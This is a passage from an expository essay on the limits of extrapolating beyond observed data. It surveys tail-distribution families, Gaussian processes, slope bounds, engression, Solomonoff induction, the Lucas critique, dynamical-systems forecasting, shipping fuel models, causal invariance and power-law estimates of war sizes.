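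Draper argues that a price of $13 was unlikely but no longer out of the question, and that people who had seen this distribution would have hedged much more. That seems right, but the expansion only partly succeeded. The actual price was still below the new distribution's 1% point, which was about $14. The mean had also moved up, away from the actual price, partly because two scenarios with a large drop in OPEC production had average forecasts of $82 and $121. The lowest average forecast in any scenario was $29, so the probability of a price near $13 depended heavily on the forecast error, which Draper had to choose himself.

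Draper also concedes that expanding a model can't protect against something totally unexpected. Before the OPEC embargo of 1973, an analyst could have reserved some probability for "other", but would have had to decide how much to reserve and which prices to assign it to. He thinks this problem has no solution.

### The normal distribution inside larger families

The same approach works for the shape of a tail. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao reanalysed Charles Darwin's data on the heights of self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants, which Ronald Fisher had analysed with a normal model. As Draper describes it, they replaced the normal error distribution with a family whose density is proportional to

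$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left|\frac{e}{\sigma}\right|^{2/(1+a)}\right)$$

Setting *a* = 0 gives the normal distribution, and *a* = 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. As *a* approaches −1, the distribution approaches a uniform distribution. Fisher had in effect assumed *a* = 0, while Box and Tiao averaged over *a*. The normal distribution is also the stable distribution with α = 2 and the limit of Student's *t* as the degrees of freedom increase. In each family, data that don't look normal move the estimate towards a distribution with different tails.

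But most of those data come from the centre of the distribution. These central observations determine *a*, and the formula then determines the tail, so the prediction depends on how this family links the centre to the tail. The Laplace distribution gives a 1 in 2.8 million chance of exceeding 10 standard deviations, while the *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives 1 in 4,800. No value of *a* produces a power law, so someone who generalised the normal model only in this way could never discover one.

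Averaging over separate families gives some protection, because the average can't fall below any one member's probability multiplied by that member's weight. The mixture of two normals that was hard to distinguish from the *t* distribution in market data gives the same event a probability of 1 in 850,000. If the *t* is correct, that estimate is too low by a factor of almost 180. Putting 10% of the weight on the *t* and 90% on the mixture gives about 1 in 46,000, which is too low by a factor of less than ten.

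The averaged figure is nearly proportional to the weight on the heavier tail, though, so raising that weight from 10% to 50% changes the figure to about 1 in 9,500. When the data can't distinguish between the two models, the weight comes mainly from the analyst's prior judgement.

### Flexible models where there are no data

Machine learning offers models with hardly any fixed form. Engelke and colleagues explain that because these models assume almost nothing about the process behind the data, they interpolate well but behave arbitrarily where there are no data. In those regions, their predictions come from defaults built into each method.

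Suppose an outcome has risen steadily as an input *x* went from 0 to 10, reaching 12 at *x* = 10, and we want to predict it at *x* = 15. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts the average observed outcome in each one. Every input above the last dividing point falls in the same region, so the tree predicts about 12 at *x* = 15, the same as at *x* = 10. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, point out that such predictions can never leave the range of the training outcomes and are often overconfident.

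A Gaussian process has a different default. It is a probability distribution over functions, with a prior mean *m*(*x*) and a covariance that says how closely the values at two inputs are related. After observing outcomes **y** with noise variance σ², the predicted mean is

$$\mu(x)=m(x)+\mathbf k(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m)$$

Here **k**(*x*) contains the covariances between *x* and the observed inputs, *K* the covariances among the observed inputs, and **m** the prior means at those inputs. A common choice is a covariance proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$ for two inputs a distance *d* apart. Far from the data, **k**(*x*) is nearly zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean. With a prior mean of 5, ℓ = 2 and a single noise-free observation of 12 at *x* = 10, the prediction at 15 is about 5.3. More observations might extend the upward trend briefly, but the prediction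 would still return to 5.

The Gaussian process at least gives wider intervals away from the data, up to the width of its prior. Andonovikj and colleagues put a Gaussian process in each final region of a tree and give it more influence as an input moves away from that region's training data. On their synthetic example, the ordinary tree's predictions flattened, while the combined model continued the trend with widening intervals. They also fit the prior mean to the data, which helps, but predictions far enough from the data still depend on the form they chose for that mean.

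For polynomials, the possible error outside the observed range grows quickly as the model becomes more flexible. If the observed range is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the true and fitted curves are polynomials of degree at most *n* that differ by at most 1 within it, their difference at a point *x* > 1 can be as large as cosh(*n* arcosh *x*). Zhang (2026) takes this classical result as a starting point in *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums*. At *x* = 1.5, a quarter of the observed range past its end, the largest possible difference is 1.5 for straight lines, 61.5 for degree 5 and about 7,600 for degree 10.

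Zhang proves a similar limit for sums of *k* waves with unknown frequencies. At a short distance δ past the end of the data, the error can grow by a factor roughly exponential in $k\sqrt\delta$. Model classes in general have no such limit. A larger family is more likely to contain the truth, but it also contains more curves that fit the data and differ from each other outside it.

### Bounding the slope

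*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) keeps the flexible model within the range of the observed data and adds one explicit assumption for extrapolating beyond it. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the slope outside this range stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside it.

In the example, suppose the observed slopes lie between 0.5 and 2. The change from *x* = 10 to *x* = 15 equals 5 times the average slope over that stretch, so

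$$12+5(0.5)=14.5\;\le\;f(15)\;\le\;12+5(2)=22$$

Each further unit of distance adds 1.5 to the width of the bounds. The tree's prediction of 12 and the Gaussian process's 5.3 are both outside the bounds. Pfister and Bühlmann show that the midpoint, here 18.25, is the single prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. With several inputs, they compute bounds from every observed point, using slopes in the direction of the new input, and keep the tightest. At points within the data, the upper and lower bounds meet.

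The assumption that the slope stays within its observed range fails for any curve that keeps getting steeper. If *f*(*x*) = *x*², the slopes between 0 and 10 run from 0 to 20, so the bounds at 15 are 100 and 200, while the true value is 225. Assuming instead that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, stays within its observed range gives exactly 225. But this kind of assumption fails for every derivative of an exponential curve, because they all keep growing.

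The order also affects the width of the bounds. Suppose that in the earlier example the slope at *x* = 10 is 1 and the observed second derivatives lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Then

$$f(15)=12+5(1)\pm\tfrac12(0.1)(5^2)=17\pm1.25$$

These bounds are much tighter than 14.5 to 22. At *x* = 40, however, they run from −3 to 87, which is wider than the slope bounds of 27 to 72. The data don't determine which order to use.

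Pfister and Bühlmann tested the method on tree measurements, predicting the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and on abalone, predicting age from size and weight. They removed one range of crown areas or shell lengths at a time and predicted the outcomes in that range. On some of these splits, standard intervals designed to contain 80% of outcomes contained too few. The adjusted intervals avoided this problem but were somewhat too wide.

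They call this encouraging but describe the extrapolation condition as "uncheckable". Removing part of a data set can show whether the slopes in that part resembled the rest, but not what happens beyond the largest tree anyone measured. Still, an advantage of the method is that its user knows what has to be true, and someone who knows the subject can say whether a steeper slope is plausible.

### Noise that extends past the data

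Most regression models add noise after applying the function, so that *Y* = *g*(*X*) + η. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, instead add noise to the input first:

$$Y=g(X+\eta)$$

Adding the noise to the input *X* before applying *g* can make observed outcomes informative about unobserved inputs. If the largest recorded input is 10 and its noise is 2, the outcome is *g*(12). Analysts can't observe the noise directly, but they can work out its distribution if *g* always increases and the noise has the same distribution at every input, with a median of zero.

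The median outcome at each input is then *g*(*x*), which reveals *g* from 0 to 10. Suppose that at *x* = 5, one outcome in ten exceeds *g*(7). Then the noise exceeds 2 one time in ten. It must do so equally often at *x* = 10, so *g*(12) is the level that one outcome in ten exceeds there, and the analyst can read it from the data.

An ordinary regression discards this information because it estimates only the mean or one quantile. Engression fits the whole distribution of outcomes. It trains a neural network *g*(*x*, ε), which takes an input and a random number ε, to minimise

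$$E\left[\,|Y-g(X,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon)-g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\right]$$

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term brings simulated outcomes close to real ones, and the second stops them from collapsing to a single value. With unlimited data, the minimum occurs when the simulated distribution matches the real one.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the largest observed input is $x_{\max}$ and the noise never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, the method recovers *g* up to $x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}$. Noisier inputs therefore allow longer extrapolation. The proof requires *g* to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing and the model to be correct. In practice, the range also depends on the amount of data, because only the largest noise values at the edge of the observed inputs provide information about *g* at the furthest inputs. In simulations with inputs up to 2 and roughly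 standard normal noise, the predicted medians were accurate up to about 4 and then began to diverge.

If the noise enters after the function, the highest outcomes at *x* = 10 are *g*(10) plus noise and contain no information about *g*(12). Under this model, increasing functions that agree inside the range of the data can differ by any amount outside it. Shen and Meinshausen analysed how engression behaves in this case, using a quadratic relation observed at only two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With enough data, the method predicts the straight line through the two average outcomes. If β is the coefficient of *x*², the error at *x* is β(*x* − $x_1$)(*x* − $x_2$), which grows quadratically as *x* moves away from the two inputs.

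An analyst can partly check where the noise enters. If it enters before *g* is applied, outcomes are more spread out where *g* is steep, whereas noise added afterwards gives the same spread everywhere. If *g* is a straight line, the two models are identical.

The method also did well on real data. Shen and Meinshausen took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health, trained on the lower or upper part of one variable, and predicted the rest. This gave 590 test cases. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above the best method's in the same case, with the neural networks' settings chosen by cross-validation.

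| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute error | 22% | 9% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Neural network, squared error | 41% | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

Shen and Meinshausen predicted each variable from the other in nearly every pair, and the noise assumption can't hold exactly in both directions unless the relation is linear. So engression seems to tolerate some violation of the assumption. Linear regression also beat the forest and the squared-error network, and Shen and Meinshausen suggest this is because many relations were close to linear outside the training range. That may also partly explain engression's success, since it tends to fall back on a straight line.

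Later work extends the idea to other kinds of unobserved conditions. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers combinations of inputs that nobody has tried, such as two drugs tested only separately. Data from the separate tests can determine the distribution of outcomes for the combination if noise enters before the function, but not in the classical models, where noise is added afterwards. *ANGLE* (2026) adapts engression to outcomes that are directions on a circle, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to text.

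None of these results removes the limit on how far we can predict from observed conditions. Suppose the true temperature of a shuttle's O-rings could differ from the recorded air temperature by a few degrees. We could then learn something about rubber at 50°F from damage on the 53°F launch, but we could learn about rubber at 31°F only if the difference could reach 22 degrees.

### Every computable model at once

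The most general model anyone has proposed comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described a way to predict a sequence by averaging over every computable probability model. Let *K*(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the model ν. The mixture gives a sequence *x* the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Simpler models get more weight, but every computable model gets some. The mixture therefore satisfies Cromwell's rule for every hypothesis a computer could represent. No program can compute *M* exactly, so it is a theoretical ideal and not a practical method.

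Suppose the sequence consists of zeros and ones, and that the true process μ is one of the models in the sum. Then *M*(*x*) can't be less than $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* identifies this inequality as the central step in the convergence proof. It implies that the expected value of log(μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*)) never exceeds *K*(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence becomes. That logarithm is a sum of contributions from the individual predictions, and each expected contribution is at least twice the expected squared error of the prediction. Hence

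$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}E\left[\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step *t*.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. On average, the mixture's probability would then be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 steps of an infinite sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 for any computable process. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the stronger result that the mixture's probabilities for the entire future also converge to the true ones.

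This is a strong guarantee for a method that assumes only computability. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) cautions that the theorem doesn't prove that the physical world meets that assumption. Even if the world does, the theorem limits the total error but not when errors occur, so it allows a large error on the first step under new conditions.

Suppose the sequence records the temperature of each shuttle launch and whether an O-ring was damaged. Program A uses one smooth curve at all temperatures. Program B uses the same curve above 40°F and a different one below, and takes 10 more bits to write, so the initial odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. Both programs assign the same probability to the result of every launch above 40°F, so no number of these launches changes the odds.

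Those odds depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for "stiffens below 40°F" could make B the shorter program, much as Goodman's "grue" looks simple to someone who grew up with it. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference matters less and less for predicting the observed sequence as data accumulate, but it matters just as much for choosing between A and B after a million warm launches as after one.

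The result about the entire future doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns only the difference between the probabilities that *M* and μ assign to an event. If *M* and μ agree to within 0.001 about every future event, and the true chance of ever launching below 40°F is 0.0001, they can still disagree completely about what would happen on such a launch. If cold launches became common, their results would soon distinguish the two programs. If nobody ever launches in the cold, the mixture's prediction for a cold launch will always depend on which program was shorter to write.

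## The view that only a stable mechanism supports extrapolation

Fitting or averaging curves can't settle what happens in conditions nobody has observed, so many economists and philosophers of science conclude that an extrapolation has to be justified by the process behind the data. On this view, a fitted model holds in new conditions only if that process does, and neither a better fit nor a more general model can substitute for that. New conditions may change only some parts of the process, so people who hold this view want to know which parts stay fixed and why.

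### Autonomy

The economist Trygve Haavelmo set out this idea in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He imagined someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road and measures exactly how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. This relation is enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy. A relation has more autonomy if it holds under a wider range of changes elsewhere in the system, as the laws of motion do in a car or in a physics-based weather model.

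A simplified car shows what the road tests leave out. Suppose the engine pushes with force *ku* at throttle setting *u*, air resistance at speed *v* is *cv*², and on a slope the car's weight pulls it back with force *w*. The forces balance at the top speed, so

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{ku-w}{c}}$$

On a flat road *w* is zero, and the tests determine only the ratio *k*/*c*. Two cars with the same ratio and the same weight perform identically in every flat-road test, but the one with the larger *k* and *c* is faster uphill.

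Autonomy is different from accuracy. The throttle curve might predict speeds on the test road better than a physical model with rough values for *k* and *c*, and still be the wrong one to use on a hill.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists were using models fitted to past data to compare policies, assuming that the fitted coefficients would stay the same. Lucas objected that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes how it sets policy, people change how they decide, and the coefficients change too.

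For example, suppose that firms' investment *y* depends on the subsidy *x* they expect next year, with strength *b*. Measure both as differences from their averages, and suppose that a fraction ρ of any change in the subsidy persists into the next year:

$$y_t=b\,E_t[x_{t+1}]+e_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=\rho x_t+u_{t+1}$$

Here *e* and *u* are random disturbances, and $E_t$ is the expectation in year *t*. Firms that understand the policy expect $\rho x_t$, so $y_t=b\rho\,x_t+e_t$, and a regression of investment on the current subsidy has a coefficient of *bρ*. With *b* = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the coefficient is 1.8. If the government makes its subsidies short-lived, with ρ = 0.3, an extra unit of subsidy raises investment by only 0.6. The old regression predicts 1.8, three times the actual effect.

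More data from the old policy would only make the estimate of 1.8 more precise. The subsidy could also stay well inside its observed range, so checking whether the new values lie within the old data wouldn't give any warning.

An economist who knows how firms decide can correct the forecast. She can find from the record of subsidies that ρ was 0.9, divide 1.8 by 0.9 to recover *b* = 2, and multiply by the new ρ to get the new coefficient, 0.6. In Haavelmo's terms, the relation between investment and the expected subsidy has more autonomy than the relation between investment and the current subsidy. But the old data fit another theory equally well, in which firms ignore the future and respond to the current subsidy with strength 1.8. If that theory is right, the original forecast was correct. Thomas Sargent showed more generally in 1976 that data from a single policy regime may not be enough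 to distinguish theories that imply different outcomes under a new regime.

The correction also assumes that firms recognise the new policy. If they take several years to learn that persistence is no longer 90%, the old coefficient will forecast well until then.

Economists dispute how much this matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the papers citing Lucas and reported in 1995 that they found virtually no evidence that the critique applied to estimated equations. Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 that the usual test has little power. When he simulated an economy in which the critique held, the test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic size.

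### A change of regime under a fixed rule

The Lucas critique concerns a change in how people decide. A system can also enter a new regime while every part of its mechanism stays the same. Consider the map

$$x_{t+1}=r\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

Here *x* could be an animal population as a share of some maximum, and *r*, the growth rate, is an operating condition. For *r* between 2.5 and 2.9, the population settles at 1 − 1/*r*, which rises from 0.600 to 0.655. At *r* = 3.2, the population alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, but someone who recorded only the earlier steady states and found exactly the right curve for them would predict that it settles at 0.688.

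The value 0.688 is still a steady state at *r* = 3.2, but it is unstable. If the population is a small distance *d* from its steady state, its distance a year later is approximately

$$r\left[1-2\left(1-\tfrac1r\right)\right]d=(2-r)\,d$$

At *r* = 2.5 the population's distance from the steady state halves each year, and at *r* = 2.9 it shrinks by only 10%. Beyond *r* = 3 the distance grows, so any small disturbance pushes the population into an alternating pattern.

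Unlike a record of steady states, a record of how the population reached them contains this information. An analyst with yearly data could fit $x_{t+1}=a\,r\,x_t-c\,r\,x_t^2$ and find that *a* and *c* both equal 1. Putting *r* = 3.2 into the fitted equation then gives the alternation between 0.51 and 0.80, even though every population in the data had reached a steady state.

Recovery slows like this before many kinds of transition, and forecasters use it as a warning sign. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) describes a model trained on simulations of three standard kinds of transition. The model detected approaching transitions better than classical warning indicators did. It was also competitive with other methods on a kind of transition it hadn't been trained on, in which a system tips because conditions change too quickly. But a warning that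 a transition is near doesn't show what will follow it.

The equation predicts the new regime only if growth continues to follow the same rule beyond the data. If food limited the growth rate, so that raising *r* above 2.95 had no effect, the population at *r* = 3.2 would settle at 0.661.

### Reconstructing dynamical systems

Researchers often don't know the equation that governs a system, so they fit a flexible model to time series and run it forward on its own output, which is called dynamical systems reconstruction. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, forecasting beyond a tipping point is much harder than coping with an ordinary distribution shift, because the system's behaviour changes qualitatively.

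*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tests this on the population map. It trains a tiny transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, with 8,304 parameters to predict the next value of *x* from the current value and *r*. In the main experiment, the training data covers only values of *r* from 2 to 3. The true map begins to cycle between two values at *r* = 3, four at about 3.45 and eight at about 3.54. The trained network produced the same sequence, but at slightly lower values of *r*. The table compares the true values of *r* at which these changes occur with those from one training run on each of two ranges.

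| Change in long-run behaviour | True map | Trained on *r* from 2 to 3 | Trained on *r* from 2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value to two | 3.000 | 2.969 | 2.930 |
| Two values to four | 3.449 | 3.393 | 3.285 |
| Four values to eight | 3.544 | 3.485 | 3.354 |

This is impressive, but the task was easier than it looks. Training runs started from populations anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99, so the training data covered nearly the whole curve relating one year's population to the next. Only the larger values of *r* were new, and increasing *r* just stretches the curve in proportion.

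The network's default shape probably helped as well. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a family of curves with a much flatter peak, it learned a curve with a rounded peak like the population map's and reproduced only one of the six doublings in the range they checked. On the original problem, a cubic polynomial, which can express the true population rule exactly, gave the correct repeating pattern in 99.8% of the cases where there was one, compared with 70% to 84% for the network.

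The network's accuracy one step ahead was also a poor guide to its long-run behaviour. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, its one-step error outside the training range fell by more than three-quarters, while the error in its long-run distribution nearly tripled.

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, got the opposite result on harder systems. One was a model of a food chain in which the predators die out once the environment's carrying capacity passes about 0.9998. They trained forecasting models on long series at capacities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, then tested them at 1.0. The transformers forecast the training series accurately, but at 1.0 all of them predicted continued oscillation instead of collapse. Reservoir computers, which are networks that keep their random internal connections fixed and train only the output weights,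 did predict the collapse. The transformers also failed on a power grid model, an optical system and a model of turbulent patterns.

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Zhai and colleagues used long series at three settings, while the population study used many short runs at settings throughout an interval. But wider training ranges didn't help Zhai and colleagues' transformers, so having too few settings probably isn't the full explanation. Both kinds of model fitted the food-chain training data well, but only one extrapolated successfully.

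Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, examine why flexible models fail at this. A common approach gives each observed system a number *l* and lets every weight in the network depend on it:

$$\theta=\theta_c+l\,\theta_v$$

In most physical systems, an operating condition affects only a small part of the mechanism. In Lorenz's model of atmospheric convection, for example, the heating strength ρ appears in one term of one equation, $\dot y=x(\rho-z)-y$. A network in which everything depends on *l* can fit the training data with many small false dependencies, whose effects grow in proportion to *l* outside the training range. Trede and colleagues therefore penalise networks in which *l* affects many weights.

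They also found that a single number ties together where a system comes to rest and how quickly it returns there after a disturbance, although the two often vary separately. In the Lorenz model, the resting points move with the square root of ρ − 1, while the terms that govern the local response include ρ itself. They therefore use one number for the weights that affect the response and another for the weights that only shift the system's position.

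They trained models at 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, where the Lorenz system settles down, and tested them up to 35, well past the onset of chaos near 24. Models with and without the penalty performed about equally well inside the training range. Outside it, the unpenalised model failed at the transition, while the penalised one reproduced the chaotic behaviour. In a second test, on a model of oscillating sugar metabolism, the training data again contained only systems that settled down. Models with two separate numbers correctly predicted that oscillations would begin and then stop again further from the training range.

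The constraints are a modest form of knowledge about mechanisms, since they describe how physical systems usually depend on their conditions without specifying an equation. But the right constraint depended on the system. Separate numbers were enough for the metabolism model, where the penalty added no consistent benefit, while the Lorenz model needed the penalty. The method also assumes that the condition enters the equations in a simple proportional way. Forecasts depended on a second extrapolation, because the researchers had to fit a curve relating *l* to the actual operating condition and extend it beyond the data.

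### Fuel and speed at sea

Forecasts for simulated systems are easy to check because the equations are known. Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) compare engineering knowledge with flexible models on real data in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*. They matched hourly tracking of cargo ships to the annual fuel use the ships reported under European rules. This gave 2,443 ship-years for dry bulk carriers, which carry goods such as coal and ore, and 1,036 for container ships. They fitted models to data from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on data from 2021.

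The standard engineering formula takes the power a ship's main engine needs to be proportional to the cube of its speed. A slower ship also takes longer, so the fuel for a fixed distance is roughly proportional to

$$v^3\times\frac1v=v^2$$

Sailing 10% slower should therefore save about 19% of the main engine's fuel at sea, ignoring changes in engine efficiency.

The formula overestimated total fuel use by 6.5% for bulk carriers in 2021 and by 13.9% for container ships, while machine-learning models were within a few percent. But when Kasahara and colleagues changed every bulk carrier's speed at sea in the data, the machine-learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use, and some predicted that faster ships would use less.

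This difference reversed the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Kasahara and colleagues valued fuel at $600 a tonne and carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, so saving a tonne of fuel and the carbon dioxide from burning it is worth nearly $1,200. They weighed this saving against the cost of longer voyages. The engineering formula implied that slowing down by 5% or 10% would be worthwhile, but the machine-learning models implied a loss.

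As in the Lucas example, the models could fail within the observed range. Kasahara and colleagues measured how far the altered ship-years lay from the data, and for 10% changes hardly any more of them were unusually distant than in the original sample. The failure wasn't limited to machine learning, since a regression that kept the form of the engineering equation but estimated its coefficients also gave too weak a response. The researchers checked whether extrapolation, measurement error or collinearity between the regression's terms could explain the results, but none fully did.

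However, the study doesn't prove that the engineering response is correct. Nobody observed how much fuel the same ships would have used at other speeds, so Kasahara and colleagues judged each model's response against the formula itself. Their only direct test of the relation between speed and fuel was to divide the ships into quarters by speed, fit models to three of the quarters, and predict the fourth. The models based on the formula transferred well for container ships, but for bulk carriers, models with the cube law fixed did worse on the slowest and fastest quarters than models that estimated the relation. The real response for bulk carriers may therefore be weaker than the formula implies, though a response close to zero would be surprising.

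The best evidence for the formula comes from fitting models to one type of ship and predicting the other. Versions of the formula with two adjustable constants were accurate to within a few percent whichever type they were fitted to, and the machine-learning models did worst. Multiplying the formula by a single estimated constant, the simplest way to combine theory and data, removed nearly all the error in the 2021 total and left the response to speed unchanged.

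### Causal predictors in new domains

An analyst who has no engineering formula can look for relations that stay the same across several sets of past conditions. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method for this, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and tests every subset of the possible predictors. A subset passes if the outcome depends on it in the same way in every environment. The method keeps only the predictors that appear in every passing subset. If the environments don't alter the mechanism that produces the outcome, and some further conditions hold, these predictors are direct causes of it.

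For example, let *C* be a cause of a disease's severity *Y*, and let *S* be a symptom:

$$Y=C+e,\qquad S=Y+h$$

The noise *e* has variance 1, and *h* has variance 0.25 in the original hospital. A prediction from the cause alone has a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from the cause and the symptom together is $C+0.8(S-C)$, which has an error of 0.2 because the symptom contains information about *e*. In a hospital that measures the symptom less precisely, the same formula has an error of $0.04+0.64\operatorname{Var}(h)$.

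| Variance of *h* in the new hospital | Error using the cause | Error using cause and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (unchanged) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 |

The causal prediction is equally accurate everywhere, but the symptom is still worth using until the variance of *h* reaches 1.5, six times its original value.

The method also needs environments that differ enough. If all the hospitals are alike, every subset of predictors passes the test, including the empty one, so no predictor appears in all of them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that in practice the method often selects no predictors or only a few of the true causes.

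Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt's *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) tested causal predictors on 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with real data from several domains. For each task, it compared models using only features selected as plausible causes of the outcome with models using all available features. The models using all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one.

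The hospital example shows how this can happen when domains differ only moderately. It doesn't explain another of their findings, that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others in a new domain, because the causal model in the example loses none. But real data sets omit many causes, and if an omitted cause varies between domains, the relation between the outcome and the recorded causes can change too.

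Kostin and colleagues accept that causal methods often lose to ordinary ones on realistic benchmarks, and examine when causal knowledge would still help. They suppose that an analyst has plenty of data from the old domain, a small labelled sample from the new one, and a list of sets of predictors that might be stable. In linear models, the analyst can reliably find the best candidate if the sample contains roughly

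$$n\approx\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}$$

cases, up to a constant, where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and its nearest rival. They also prove that no method can manage with substantially fewer. In the hospital example, the gap is 1.6 when the variance of *h* is 4 but only 0.064 when it is 1.4, so the second case takes about 25 times as much data. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when the wrong predictors do the most damage.

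These results count against the rule that one should predict only from causes. They count less strongly against the claim that extrapolation depends on stable mechanisms, because the process by which a disease produces symptoms is also a mechanism and may be as stable as the process that causes the disease. An analyst planning to intervene has a stronger reason to separate causes from effects, since treating a symptom may not affect the disease.

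### Local facts and the extrapolator's circle

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton gives a general defence of relying on knowledge of the subject. He argues that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal rule, make an inductive inference good. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, it is reasonable to conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. An inference of the same form about wax would be poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton's account also gives an answer to Goodman's riddle, since what chemists know about the colour of emeralds doesn't involve the date of examination.

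One objection is that the facts about elements also came from induction, so they need further facts to support them. Norton replies that scientific claims support one another, like the stones of an arch, and that no single rule has to hold up the rest. This seems a fair description of how scientists work, but it helps less when the fact that licenses the inference is uncertain outside the observed range, as with the claim that growth in the population map continues to increase with *r*.

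Daniel Steel calls a related difficulty the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats, and researchers want to know whether it also causes cancer in humans. They need to show that the mechanism is similar in both species. But if that requires knowing how the chemical affects humans, they must already have the answer the rat study was supposed to provide.

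Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the species are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect on mice. The important difference is in how well the liver neutralises the poison. Researchers can study that step in human tissue without giving anyone cancer, and in this respect humans resemble rats more than mice. The comparison still depends on knowing the main stages of the mechanism and not missing a difference at one of them. It also requires some access to the new case, which an economist may not have when studying a policy that no government has tried.

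The shuttle engineers did have such access, because they could cool an O-ring without launching a shuttle. Morton Thiokol had compressed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart to see whether the rubber would spring back. On the launch pad, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. According to the Presidential Commission's report, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

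These tests gave a physical reason to expect worse sealing in the cold, but they did not give a probability of damage, because they were done with plates and without the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place. Six of the seven launches at 75°F or above had undamaged rings, even though rings recovered slowly at 75°F in the laboratory.

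## Estimating wars larger than any on record

Nobody can run a trial of a war that kills a billion people, as engineers could test an O-ring by cooling a spare. Estimates of such wars are based on smaller ones, so they depend on whether the tail of the distribution of war sizes continues beyond the largest war on record. Two people using much the same record estimated the annual chance of a war that kills everyone, one at about 1 in 8,000 and the other at about 1 in 16 trillion.

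### The record and the power law

Most of this work uses the Correlates of War data set, which covers wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 that began between 1823 and 2003, on average one every 1.91 years. Half of them killed fewer than about 8,000 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

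Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths and found a tail index of 0.53. (He reports 1.53, the exponent of the density, which is always one higher.) A goodness-of-fit test found no conflict between the data and the power law. The chance that a war kills more than *x* people is then

$$P(X>x)\approx\frac{51}{95}\left(\frac{x}{7061}\right)^{-0.53}$$

This gives about 1 war in 114 as large as the Second World War and 1 in 3,000 with 8 billion battle deaths. Changing the index by its stated uncertainty of 0.07 in either direction makes the second figure 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 1,100, which is a modest range for such a long extrapolation.

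The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted his own power law in his book *Only the Dead* and got very similar results. He put the chance that a given war kills 8 billion people in battle at at least 3 in 10,000. In an article from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he explained that under a power law, only chance separates a small war from a huge one. Leaders don't like to lose, so they take steps that each seem reasonable but together can end in catastrophe.

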